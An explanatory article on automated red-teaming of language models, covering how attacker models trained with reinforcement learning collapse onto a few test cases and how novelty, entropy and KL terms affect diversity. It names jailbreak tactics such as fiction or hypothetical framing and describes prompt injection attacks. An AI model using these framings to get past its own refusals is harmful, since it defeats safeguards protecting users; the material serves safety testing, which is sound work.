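# Novelty bonuses in curiosity-driven automated red-teaming of language models

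## Training one language model to find another's failures

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find out where it fails before outsiders attack it. To red-team a language model, a tester usually writes a prompt and checks whether the reply is abusive or dangerous, leaks private data, or otherwise breaks the developer's rules. In automated red-teaming, a second language model, called the attacker, writes the prompts. The model under test is the target, and each prompt or scripted conversation the attacker writes is a test case. Attackers rewarded only for success tend to settle on a few prompts and repeat them. The most direct remedy researchers have tried is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for test cases unlike those the attacker has already produced.

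### From human testers to a generated test set

People first searched for language models' failures by hand, which was slow. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) described the automated method that later work builds on. They objected that hand-written tests are expensive, which limits their number, and that annotators write only the kinds of tests that occur to them. Their cautionary example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but still had to take Tay down after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers.

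A newer reason is that developers now train models on successful attacks so that the models learn to resist them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPT-Red* that fixed collections of attacks are small enough for a model to overfit. The model learns to resist the patterns in the collection but remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

The target in the 2022 experiment was a chatbot that DeepMind had made by giving Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a hand-written preamble. The attacker was also Gopher, but its preamble was a single line introducing a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Perez and colleagues sampled continuations of the list until they had half a million distinct questions. They called this method "zero-shot" because the attacker had not been trained for the task. The target answered every question, and a third model, the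 failure classifier, judged whether each answer was offensive. The classifier was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. It flagged 18,444 answers, or 3.7% of the total.

That rate is low, but the questions took almost no effort to generate, and few were offensive in themselves. The classifier rated only 2.3% of the zero-shot questions as offensive, against 36% of the questions in the human-written dataset. The model was therefore finding bad behavior that innocent users might encounter, while the human adversaries relied more on provocation. Perez and colleagues also listed the 100 noun phrases that most reliably indicated an offensive reply, and 37 of them did not appear in the human dataset. Some findings suggested a direct fix. For example, one offensive joke that the chatbot often repeated appeared 546 times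 in Gopher's training text, from which it could be removed.

The failure classifier does not have to be a neural network. Perez and colleagues also searched the same half-million replies for runs of 13 consecutive words copied from the training data, and found 1,709 replies that contained one. With any classifier, people can weed out false alarms by reading the flagged replies, but they never see the failures it misses. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more of these failures but also produces more false alarms.

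### One training step

Sampling from an untrained attacker finds whatever failures its ordinary output happens to hit. Training makes the hits more frequent: Perez and colleagues' most aggressively trained attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, at a heavy price in variety. A single step of such training goes like this:

1. The attacker receives a short instruction or opening text, z, and writes a test case, x.
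2. The target reads x and writes a response, y.
3. The failure classifier scores the response. The score R(y) is higher the more harmful the response.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights, so that test cases with high scores become more probable and those with low scores less so.

In the basic version, training updates only the attacker. The procedure needs only the target's answers, so it also works on models whose internals the tester cannot inspect.

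Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write down what this training tries to maximize. In short form it is

E[R(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the attacker, which assigns each possible test case x a probability π(x|z) given the instruction z. E is the average over many rounds, with z drawn from a dataset of instructions, x from the attacker and y from the target. The frozen reference model, π_ref, is usually a copy of the attacker from before training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker has moved from π_ref. It is the average of the logarithm of π(x|z)/π_ref(x|z) over the test cases the attacker writes, and it is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

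To illustrate the effect of β with invented numbers, suppose the attacker now writes a certain test case 1,000 times as often as the reference model would. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so with β at 0.02 the penalty is 0.14. If R runs from 0 to 1, a fully successful attack still scores 0.86 after the penalty. With β at 0.2 the penalty is 1.4, which exceeds the maximum R, and training will push the attacker back toward the reference model's behavior. The penalty is usually included to keep test cases in natural language. Without it, an attacker can drift into gibberish that gets a high R but that no user would type.

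### PPO and GRPO

Hong and colleagues maximized the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The attacker writes a batch of test cases, and PPO computes an advantage for each token (a word or piece of a word), which measures how much better the result was than a second network, the value model, had predicted. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Its distinctive feature is a limit on each update. Once a token's probability has moved in the favored direction by more than a set fraction of its old value, often 20%, PPO stops pushing it further in that direction. This keeps one lucky batch from changing the model too much. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled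 so that random behavior got 0 and the best run got 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit or penalty.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. GRPO drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the model being trained. Instead, the attacker writes a group of test cases for the same instruction, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two test cases out of eight succeed and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Comparing test cases this way only works with enough of them, so developers often run GRPO with far more samples per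 prompt than PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. GRPO also usually applies the KL penalty directly in the training loss, while PPO for language models subtracts it from the reward. Several attackers built in 2026 use GRPO, including the one in *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI has since trained an attacker, GPT-Red, in what Wallace and colleagues call the largest documented safety training run on a language model. GPT-Red specializes in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as a search result or a file. Its targets train at the same time, earning reward when they resist the attack and still finish the user's task. The attacker may try drafts on a target before it submits a final version, and it earns no reward for an attack that breaks the rules of the scenario. On scenarios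 from a 2025 prompt injection competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human red-teamers had, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. Even so, one of the design goals Wallace and colleagues list is that a strong attacker should not "collapse to a single style of attack".

### What a tester loses when the attacker narrows

In this literature, collapse means that the attacker narrows to a few near-identical test cases. According to Song and colleagues, this weakens a safety evaluation because the tester keeps checking near-duplicates of one attack and learns little about the harms the evaluation was supposed to probe.

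Diversity is how much the test cases in a set differ from one another. Coverage is the share of the target's distinct kinds of failure that the test cases reach. A tester can measure diversity from the test cases alone, but coverage also depends on the target. Hong and colleagues stress the difference because a handful of very dissimilar test cases can be diverse and still miss most of the target's failures.

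Suppose a target model has 40 kinds of failure. One attacker writes 1,000 test cases, and all of them succeed by exploiting the same weakness. Another also writes 1,000, of which only 50 succeed, but those 50 fall into 20 kinds. The first attacker has a higher attack success rate (the share of test cases that produce a failure), at 100% compared with 5%, but it covers only 2.5% of the kinds of failure, while the second covers 50%. If the developer fixes everything an attacker found, 39 kinds of failure remain after the first attacker and 20 after the second. The first attacker's 999 repeats are still somewhat useful, because they show how reliably the weakness can be triggered and supply varied wordings for training a fix, but they don't reveal any of the other 39 kinds.

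Something like this seems to have happened in *PIPETTE* (2026), where He, Wang and colleagues ran two existing prompt injection attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith collected 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. The researchers then trained the model to resist one collection or the other and tested it against three unfamiliar attack methods. The most effective of the three succeeded on 47.5% of tasks after reinforcement learning on the larger collection, and on 27.5% after the same training on the smaller one. Across two target models and two ways of training the defense, the target ended up less robust in three of four settings when it was trained on attacks from the attacker with more successes.

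That tally is weaker evidence than it seems. The final test had 40 tasks, and three of the four differences were only one or two tasks each, so the evidence comes mostly from the one large gap. He and colleagues think the extra successes came from applying the same few tactics to more tasks. At the least, the number of successes poorly predicted how useful they were.

Nobody has a full list of a real target's failures, so researchers can't compute coverage exactly and use proxies instead. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), for example, gives each method 1,024 attacks, clusters the successful ones by similarity of meaning, and reports the number of clusters alongside the attack success rate. The number of clusters depends on how similar two attacks must be to share one, a threshold the experimenter chooses.

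### Curiosity, from game rooms to prompts

The idea of rewarding novelty is older than language models. Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare, because an agent that never finds one has nothing to learn from. Curiosity methods therefore add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, or situations, such as a new room in a video game. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes the general form, in which the reward at each moment is the task's own reward plus a bonus that is higher in novel states than in familiar ones. In the simplest version the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state so far, so it is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Another version, which goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, trains a network to predict what the agent will observe and rewards the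 agent for the network's errors, which shrink as the network gains experience. A known problem is that random observations, such as static on a television, stay unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors may never stop watching them. Burda and colleagues avoided this by choosing a prediction problem with no randomness in it, and their agent found more than half the rooms in the notoriously hard game Montezuma's Revenge without any reward from the game.

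In red-teaming, the test case takes the place of the state. Counting exact repeats doesn't work here because two prompts rarely match word for word. Nearly every count would be one, and moving a comma would earn the full bonus. Games with very many states have the same problem, and one solution there was to estimate how familiar a state is from its resemblance to earlier ones. Hong and colleagues do much the same with text. They keep a history of all the test cases the attacker has written during training, and give a new one a larger bonus the less it resembles them in wording and meaning. As similar test cases accumulate, the next one like them earns a smaller bonus, so the attacker does better to try something else. The bonus is added to R(y), so an unusual test case that draws a harmless reply can still score higher than a familiar one that also draws a harmless reply.

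## Why attackers rewarded only for success repeat themselves

Hong and colleagues conjecture that the basic objective naturally leads attackers to repeat themselves, though it doesn't reward repetition, because training keeps reinforcing whatever has already worked and no term rewards trying anything new.

Training acts directly only on test cases that the attacker happens to write. Early on, nearly all of them fail, so the update strongly favors the few that succeed. In GRPO, when rewards are 1 or 0 and a share p of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1−p)/p). A lone success among 16 test cases has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, compared with only 1 when half the group succeeds. A tactic (the general approach an attack takes) that happens to work first therefore gets much stronger reinforcement than an equally good one that turns up later.

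Once a test case succeeds and is reinforced, the attacker writes it and similar ones more often. These succeed again and earn more reinforcement. Because probabilities must sum to one, all other test cases become rarer, including ones that would have worked just as well.

Nothing in the objective discourages repetition. The score R(y) depends only on the target's response, so against an unchanging target the thousandth copy of a test case gets the same score as the first. The KL penalty compares the attacker with the reference model, not with what the attacker has already written. If R(y) were the only term, an attacker that wrote one best test case forever would be optimal. Hong and colleagues add that even an attacker that stays somewhat random can keep drawing from the same few successes.

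### What the best possible attacker would write

Part of this argument can be checked exactly, because the objective with the KL penalty has a known solution. Let R(x) be the average score of the target's responses to test case x, and leave out the instruction z for brevity. The attacker that maximizes the objective is

π*(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for R(x) and put the result back into the objective, which becomes

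β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every attacker. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other attacker does as well as π*.

For two test cases a and b, the solution gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)]·exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Hong and colleagues set β to 0.001. Suppose test case a scores 0.91 on average and test case b scores 0.90. A tester would want to know about both. But the gap of 0.01 divided by 0.001 is 10, and exp(10) is about 22,000, so the best attacker's odds of writing a rather than b are about 22,000 times the reference model's. At this setting, an attacker that writes almost nothing but its top-scoring test case has solved the stated problem correctly. With β at 0.1, the same gap would change the odds by only about 10%, but the attacker would also be much less free to move toward test cases that work.

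When a and b score equally, however, the exponential is 1, and the best attacker keeps the reference model's proportions. If the reference model writes a ten times as often as b, so does π*. An attacker that stops writing b altogether has moved away from the optimum, and the training process must be the cause.

A toy model shows how that can happen. The attacker has one adjustable number per test case and writes each test case with probability proportional to the exponential of its number. There is no KL penalty. Under the basic policy gradient, which PPO and GRPO build on, the number for each successful test case rises at a rate proportional to its current probability, because that is how often the attacker writes it and is rewarded. Suppose test cases a and b always succeed and start at 2% and 0.2%, while a great many test cases that always fail share the remaining 97.8%. By the time the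 attacker succeeds 99% of the time, the ratio of a's probability to b's has grown from 10 to 1 to about 44,000 to 1, only because a started out more likely.

A small KL penalty would eventually restore the 10-to-1 ratio, but extremely slowly, because the correction to b also depends on how often the attacker writes b. Real attackers use the same weights for every test case, so reinforcing one also makes similar ones more likely, and which successes come first depends on chance. The toy figures won't apply to real attackers, but they show that an attacker can collapse even when the test cases it drops are as good as those it keeps.

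### Two early cases

The first reported cases involve models that are now long out of date. Perez and colleagues expected the problem, so they included a KL penalty to keep reinforcement learning from collapsing to a single high-reward output, and they tried three strengths of it. Their attacker started as a copy of Gopher fine-tuned on questions that had drawn offensive replies. With the strongest penalty, its questions were about as varied, and about as likely to draw an offensive reply, as those written by paid human adversaries. With the weakest penalty, the attacker succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

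Collapse can also make the attacker fail. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT-2 attacker with PPO to draw toxic text from a larger GPT-2 model. The reward combined the failure classifier's confidence that the target's output was harmful with a term for diversity within each batch of prompts. With both terms, the target's output was toxic 31% of the time on average, compared with less than 1% for its unprompted text. When they removed the diversity term, the attacker wrote repetitive prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the target's completions were toxic.

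This second outcome doesn't fit the simple explanation that the attacker repeats what works. A likely explanation is that the reward was a graded confidence score, so training could reinforce prompts that failed but scored higher than the rest of the batch. If the attacker settles on such prompts early, it stops producing the variety it needs to find one that succeeds.

Casper and colleagues repeated the comparison in an experiment that tried to elicit false statements from a version of GPT-3. Without the diversity term, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. The term reduced this collapse, but the attackers still wrote mostly about American party politics and Russia.

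Later papers have described this diversity term in different ways, but Casper and colleagues computed it from the target model's own embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. They rewarded the attacker for large cosine distances between the embeddings of the prompts in a batch. Cosine distance is zero when two vectors point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. For GPT-3, whose internals they couldn't access, they used a separate embedding model. The term ignores earlier batches, so an attacker could write the same varied batch every time without lowering its reward.

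Hong and colleagues used this method as a baseline, but they describe it as rewarding diversity in the target's responses, which would be a different incentive. Copies of one prompt earn nothing under the original term because the distance between them is zero, but they could earn a good deal under a term for varied responses, since a target often answers the same prompt differently each time. In the samples that Hong and colleagues printed, the attacker trained on their version repeated one prompt word for word and got varied replies. If their implementation matched their description, the baseline's weak results are little evidence of how well the original term works.

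### Narrowing in newer attackers

Larger models and newer algorithms have not removed the problem. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to co-train an attacker and a target, which took turns adapting to each other. They reported that the attacker's word choices became less random and its attacks less diverse over training. They stopped training the target once the attacker's reward leveled off, because further training risked fitting the target to the attacker's narrow range of attacks.

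Their attacker's reward covered more than success. A judge model scored the target's response for relevance, harm and detail. It also scored the test case for sticking to the assigned request, following the assigned strategy and reading coherently. None of these scores depended on whether the test case differed from others. The argument for collapse therefore applies to any attacker whose reward doesn't depend on such differences, even if it is rewarded for more than success.

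Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker for 200 steps and had it write eight test cases for each of a set of harmful requests. About 84% succeeded. In the samples they read, the attacker almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel and varied only the phrasing. They attribute this repetition to the reward, which favors any framing that works reliably and "provides no gradient toward alternative strategies". Two other attackers, trained with controls on entropy, also used a narrow set of tactics.

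The target in this experiment, GPT-4.1, stayed fixed, so the figures do not measure the loss under co-training. The comparison also included no untrained attacker, so it can't show how much training had reduced diversity.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured that loss of diversity under co-training. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, the target was Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, and the reward was 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. In each of three runs, the attacker wrote 16 test cases for each of 96 harmful requests before every update. The attacker chose its own tactics because its instructions named none. After every two attacker updates, the target trained on a sample of the successful attacks and learned to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given. Each run had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates.

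To track diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight test cases for each of 26 other requests after every update. The measure was the average cosine distance between test cases for the same request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker, so a value of 1 means no loss of diversity. Before training, Tava decided to count a reduction as real only if the value and its whole 95% confidence interval fell below 0.75 while the attacker became more successful.

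At the final check, the three attackers kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original spread, and all three met the standard. They had narrowed much less than in the worst early cases. Meanwhile, their first tries worked against the original target on 85%, 58% and 77% of requests, up from 4%, 0% and 0%. By the last update, near-duplicates made up between 13% and 21% of the comparisons, up from less than 5%.

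In two of the three runs, diversity rose before it fell. In one, it rose to 1.41 times its starting value after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In another, it reached 1.66 after the second update. In the third, it began at about 1 and then fell. A plausible reason for the early rises is that successes were still scarce, at about 4% of test cases, and used several tactics, so training reinforced several tactics before one became dominant.

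One tactic took over in two of the three runs. Tava used embeddings to sort successful test cases into seven tactics. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Asking for the content in another format, the most common tactic early on, fell from 53% to 16%. By the last update, hypothetical framing accounted for 79%, 63% and 32% of successes in the three runs. The run with 32% still used four tactics regularly, yet it lost about as much spread as the others. Evidently, an attacker's test cases can become more uniform even while it keeps using several tactics.

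Length explains part of the decline. The attackers' test cases grew longer during training, roughly doubling in two runs, and longer texts tended to have closer embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only test cases of similar length, the attackers kept 71%, 68% and 72% of their spread, a loss of about 30%, compared with nearly 40% on the main measure. The run whose test cases grew by only 16% lost as much as the others, so length is unlikely to be the main cause. Tava added the similar-length comparison after the original plan, and the intervals for the share of spread kept stay below 100% but reach slightly above 75%.

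The stopping point is a bigger concern. Tava ended the training partly to save money, but decided to do so after seeing all three runs drop clearly below 0.75. Because the measure fluctuates, stopping at such a moment can exaggerate a decline. One run had fallen to 0.66 at update 16 and was back at 0.83 two updates later. The final checks used new samples, but from the same attackers. A fourth run, from a companion study, reached 0.55 after the same number of updates, so the stopping point is unlikely to explain the whole decline, though the exact size of the loss is less certain.

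### Does an adapting target help?

The companion study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), examines why attacks become less diverse. Co-training was one possible cause, because fewer attacks work as the target learns to refuse more of them, which might narrow the attacker's range. Tava therefore compared a co-trained run with one in which the target never changed, and with a co-trained run in which the attacker learned at half the rate.

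| | Co-trained target | Frozen target | Co-trained target, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity kept after 12 attacker updates | 89% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Diversity kept after 24 attacker updates | 55% | 52% | 71% |
| First update with diversity below 75% | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Test cases that succeeded against the original target after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker facing a frozen target lost diversity sooner, so this loss does not require the target to adapt. Adaptation appears to have delayed it by about six updates. Slower learning delayed it further, but that attacker was also less successful. When Tava compared the runs at similar, intermediate levels of success, the slower attacker was less diverse than the one in the ordinary co-trained run.

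Each condition had only one run, and chance differences between runs were large. The co-trained and frozen conditions were identical until the target's first update, but their diversity already differed by 0.16 by then. Still, the four ordinary co-trained runs in the two studies averaged 76% after 12 updates, far above the 50% for the frozen target, so there is probably a delay, though its length is uncertain.

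The reason for the delay is also unclear. Tava found that test cases resembling earlier successes kept the same advantage immediately after a target update as at other times, which seems to count against the obvious explanation that a repeated attack stops working once the target has trained on it. Each of those updates was small, at about 12 optimizer steps, and the attacker's success rate held up against the updated target. Heavier retraining might have a stronger effect. *Active Attacks*, a 2026 paper, builds on this idea by periodically retraining the target for safety so that the attacker has to adapt. Its premise is that attackers have little reason to explore once they have found prompts with high rewards.

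### Where the narrowing begins

Tava also traced the narrowing through the steps of the training loop. If reinforcement is the cause, successful test cases should already be more alike than the attacker's output as a whole, because training moves the attacker toward them. This was true in the three earlier runs. At all 72 attacker updates, starting with the first, the successful test cases for a given request were closer together than all the valid test cases for it. The 72 comparisons come from only three attackers, so they are much weaker evidence than 72 separate experiments would be.

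A test case was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed when its nearest neighbor in the previous batch had succeeded than when that neighbor had failed. This held for the frozen target too. The advantage could come from a weakness in the target, a bias in the failure classifier or the content of the attacks. The study used only one classifier and no human check, so its results can't separate these explanations.

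In the co-trained run, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of test cases around updates 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% by the last four updates. At first, test cases with the common opening had positive average advantages, so training made them more likely. Once they dominated, their average advantage was close to zero, and the remaining alternatives had clearly negative ones. GRPO penalizes a failure heavily when most of its group succeeds. In a group of 16 where 15 succeed, the one failure gets an advantage of −3.9. An alternative that works fairly often, but less reliably than the common opening, can therefore be penalized heavily whenever it fails.

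The alternatives still worked fairly often. Over the last six updates of that run, 52% of them succeeded, compared with 62% of test cases with the common opening. Most testers would want to keep attacks that work half the time. But Tava's β was 0.005, so if those rates reflect a lasting difference in quality, the formula for π* favors the common opening by a factor of exp(0.10/0.005), or about 485 million. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would make the preference stronger. On these figures, better optimization would not bring the alternatives back, because the objective favors dropping them. However, training may have caused part of the gap, since an attacker that keeps writing one kind of test case may get better at it.

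A measure based on wording showed almost none of this change. The test cases for a given request shared few three-word sequences before training and just as few afterward, even though their openings became more similar and their embeddings moved closer together.

Tava also ruled out some technical explanations. The attacker trained on a random sample of at most 512 test cases per update, and that sample was as diverse as the full set. Very large early updates may have given the frozen-target run a head start, but the run with half the learning rate had almost no such head start and still lost 29% of its diversity.

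Tava did not measure the last link in the causal chain, which is whether each update made particular successful test cases more probable. In the three earlier runs, tactics that were overrepresented among successes showed almost no consistent tendency to become more common in the next batch. This counts somewhat against the reinforcement account, although the automatic labels for tactics are coarse. None of the runs changed the reward, either. Tava suggests adding a reward term for differences between attacks and checking whether diversity rises while the success rate stays level.

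## Entropy bonuses, sampling temperature and the KL penalty

Rewarding differences between attacks, as Tava suggests, requires a way to compare them. An entropy bonus, a higher sampling temperature and a heavier KL penalty are simpler remedies that keep the attacker more random without comparing or storing attacks. Hong and colleagues tested each against their novelty bonus.

### Randomness and novelty

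An entropy bonus adds −λ_E·log π(x|z) to the reward for test case x, where λ_E is a positive weight. A test case that the attacker had a 1-in-10 chance of writing gets a bonus of 2.3·λ_E, and one with a 1-in-1,000 chance gets 6.9·λ_E. The attacker's entropy is the average of −log π(x|z) over everything it might write, and is highest when all outputs are equally likely.

Suppose an attacker picks evenly among ten prompts. Its entropy is log 10, or about 2.3, on every draw, so its entropy bonus never falls. But it needs only about 29 draws on average to write all ten, and everything after that is a repeat. A novelty bonus would shrink as repeats accumulated in the history. The entropy bonus depends only on the attacker's current probabilities, so an attacker could even let a prompt become rare and then earn a large bonus for returning to it.

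Entropy also ignores how similar the prompts are to each other. An attacker that picks evenly among 1,000 rewordings of one attack has an entropy of 6.9 nats, three times that of an attacker that picks evenly among ten prompts that each use a different tactic.

Temperature changes how the attacker samples but does not change the reward. At temperature T, the odds between two possible next tokens are the original odds raised to the power 1/T. Odds of 10 to 1 become about 27 to 1 at a temperature of 0.7 and about 3 to 1 at 2.0. Training can cancel this effect because the raw score for each token is divided by T before the scores are converted to probabilities. An attacker that learns to double its scores has the same token probabilities at a temperature of 2.0 as it originally had at 1.0.

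### The best attacker with an entropy bonus

The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(x)·log π_ref(x)

where H(π) is the attacker's entropy and the sum runs over all test cases. With the instruction z left out again, adding λ_E·H(π) to the earlier objective therefore gives

Σ π(x)·[R(x) + β·log π_ref(x) − (β+λ_E)·log π(x)]

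The probabilities must sum to one, a condition that a Lagrange multiplier μ can enforce, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does for the KL penalty alone. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(x) is zero:

R(x) + β·log π_ref(x) − (β+λ_E)·(log π(x) + 1) + μ = 0

Since μ is the same for every test case, solving for π(x) gives

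π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(β/(β+λ_E))·exp(R(x)/(β+λ_E))

Setting λ_E to zero brings back the solution for the KL penalty alone.

Hong and colleagues set β to 0.001 and λ_E to 0.01. Under the KL penalty alone, a gap of 0.01 in average score multiplies the odds of the better test case by about 22,000. With the entropy bonus, the factor is exp(0.01/0.011), or about 2.5, so the best attacker would write both test cases often. But a gap of 0.1 still makes the better one more likely by about 8,900 to 1. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note that a regularizer made of entropy alone has the same weakness, because the odds always grow exponentially with the gap in reward.

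The entropy bonus also never changes which of two test cases the optimal attacker is more likely to generate, which depends on β, the rewards and the reference model. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, an output with reward 0.75 is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model as an output with reward 1.0. The optimal policy generates the lower-reward output more often when β is above 0.132 and the higher-reward one more often when β is below it. Adding an entropy bonus would move the odds toward even in both cases but leave this threshold unchanged.

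The entropy bonus does weaken the reference model's influence on the attacker. The exponent on the reference model's probabilities falls from 1 to 0.001/0.011, or about 0.09. If the reference model writes one test case ten times as often as another and the two score equally, the best attacker writes it only 1.2 times as often. This helps a tester because rare but effective test cases become more likely to appear. Hong and colleagues wanted the attacker to be able to move away from the reference model, since that model may be bad at red-teaming. But the same exponent applies to nonsense, so a string that is a million times less likely than a sensible prompt under the reference model is only 3.5 times less likely under the best attacker, if it scores as well.

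The entropy bonus can also reward nonsense. GPT-2, the attacker in these experiments, chooses among 50,257 tokens, so an attacker that writes ten tokens uniformly at random has an entropy of about 108. With λ_E at 0.01, it receives a bonus of 1.08, slightly more than the highest possible success score, and a KL penalty with β at 0.001 offsets little of that. An attacker that succeeds with varied prompts still gets a higher total reward, because it receives some entropy bonus as well. With λ_E at 1.0, the random attacker's bonus is 108, and success adds little by comparison.

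With this kind of formula, if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum, but that probability can be very small. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.001 and no separate entropy bonus, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one output more than 10^43 times as likely as another. An attacker that writes 100,000 test cases will almost certainly never produce the less likely one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the nonzero probabilities that KL and entropy terms prevent collapse, but this example shows that nonzero probability isn't enough to prevent it.

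### Why training can miss the optimum

The formula describes an attacker that could represent any probability distribution and train for as long as it needed. In the main experiments by Hong and colleagues, the attacker was a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. For one task they trained only two of its layers, and they stopped after 1,000 rounds and 100,000 test cases. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also cites Eysenbach and Levine for the warning that an entropy bonus doesn't prevent collapse once a model is confident in a suboptimal solution.

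In a small experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 and rewarded both answers equally. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model favored. They present this as support for their theory, and it does fit their point that training won't promote the rarer answer. But the optimum for equal rewards keeps the original odds between the two answers, so the training process must have caused at least part of this collapse, as in the toy model.

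GRPO's usual KL term has a different optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues note that it may in effect penalize KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the attacker's. The exponential formula doesn't apply to that penalty, so it is only a rough guide to Tava's attackers, which used a KL term of this type. GX-Chen and colleagues also find that either direction of the KL divergence tends to favor a single solution when β is small, so the different penalty doesn't restore diversity.

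Research on reasoning models has also shown that entropy depends on details outside the objective. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces most of the drop in entropy to tokens with positive advantages, which fits the account that collapse comes from reinforcing early successes. According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO loses entropy, while two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, tend to preserve it, and the number format used for the calculations also affects entropy. Two testers with identical rewards could therefore get attackers with quite different amounts of randomness.

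### What happened when researchers turned each knob

Hong and colleagues varied the settings one at a time. In their task, the attacker added a few words to the start of a movie review, and the target, another GPT-2 model, continued the text. A response counted as a failure if a classifier rated it toxic.

Raising β made the test cases more diverse but less successful, and no value tested matched the novelty-trained attacker on both measures. Perez and colleagues had found the same trade-off with a much larger attacker. The trade-off follows from the formula for the KL penalty alone, since a higher β also ties the attacker more closely to a reference model that rarely succeeds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty counteracts this pressure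 without removing it, so someone has to tune the balance.

A KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001 may have little effect. In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt several red-teaming methods with GPT-2, giving the KL penalty and the entropy bonus a weight of 0.001 each. They list the KL penalty among the necessary ingredients, but in their comparison the curiosity method scored about the same without it. The score fell sharply when they also removed LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones frozen. LoRA probably kept the attacker so close to its starting point that the penalty made little difference.

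Higher sampling temperatures had similar results. When Hong and colleagues trained ordinary attackers at temperatures up to 2.0, the test cases became more diverse, but even at 2.0 they were far less diverse than those from the novelty-trained attacker, which sampled at only 0.7. Tava's much larger attackers sampled at 1.0 with a KL penalty, and their attacks still became less varied.

On its own, the entropy bonus had the smallest effect. It slightly raised success and the diversity of the test cases' sentence embeddings, but it didn't change diversity under SelfBLEU, a score for shared word sequences. It was more useful when combined with both novelty bonuses, one for wording and one for meaning. The attacker with all three bonuses was the most diverse and had about the same success as the others. Results were similar for entropy weights below 1.0, but a weight of 1.0 cut success considerably,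 which is the direction the calculation for random tokens predicts.

Later researchers have had trouble setting this weight. In *Magistral* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, the same entropy bonus had opposite effects on two datasets. The entropy of a model with 3 billion parameters fell despite the bonus when it trained on mathematics alone, but rose far too high when the data also included programming problems. The *Magistral* team instead relaxed the limit on how much each update can raise a token's probability. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same two outcomes and concludes that a fixed bonus "has no stable setting". Taken literally, that is too strong, since the objective has exactly one optimum for any fixed weights. But the optimum depends on the gaps between rewards and on how many worthless outputs are available, and both differ between tasks. A fixed weight also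 can't adjust as the pressure toward collapse changes during training.

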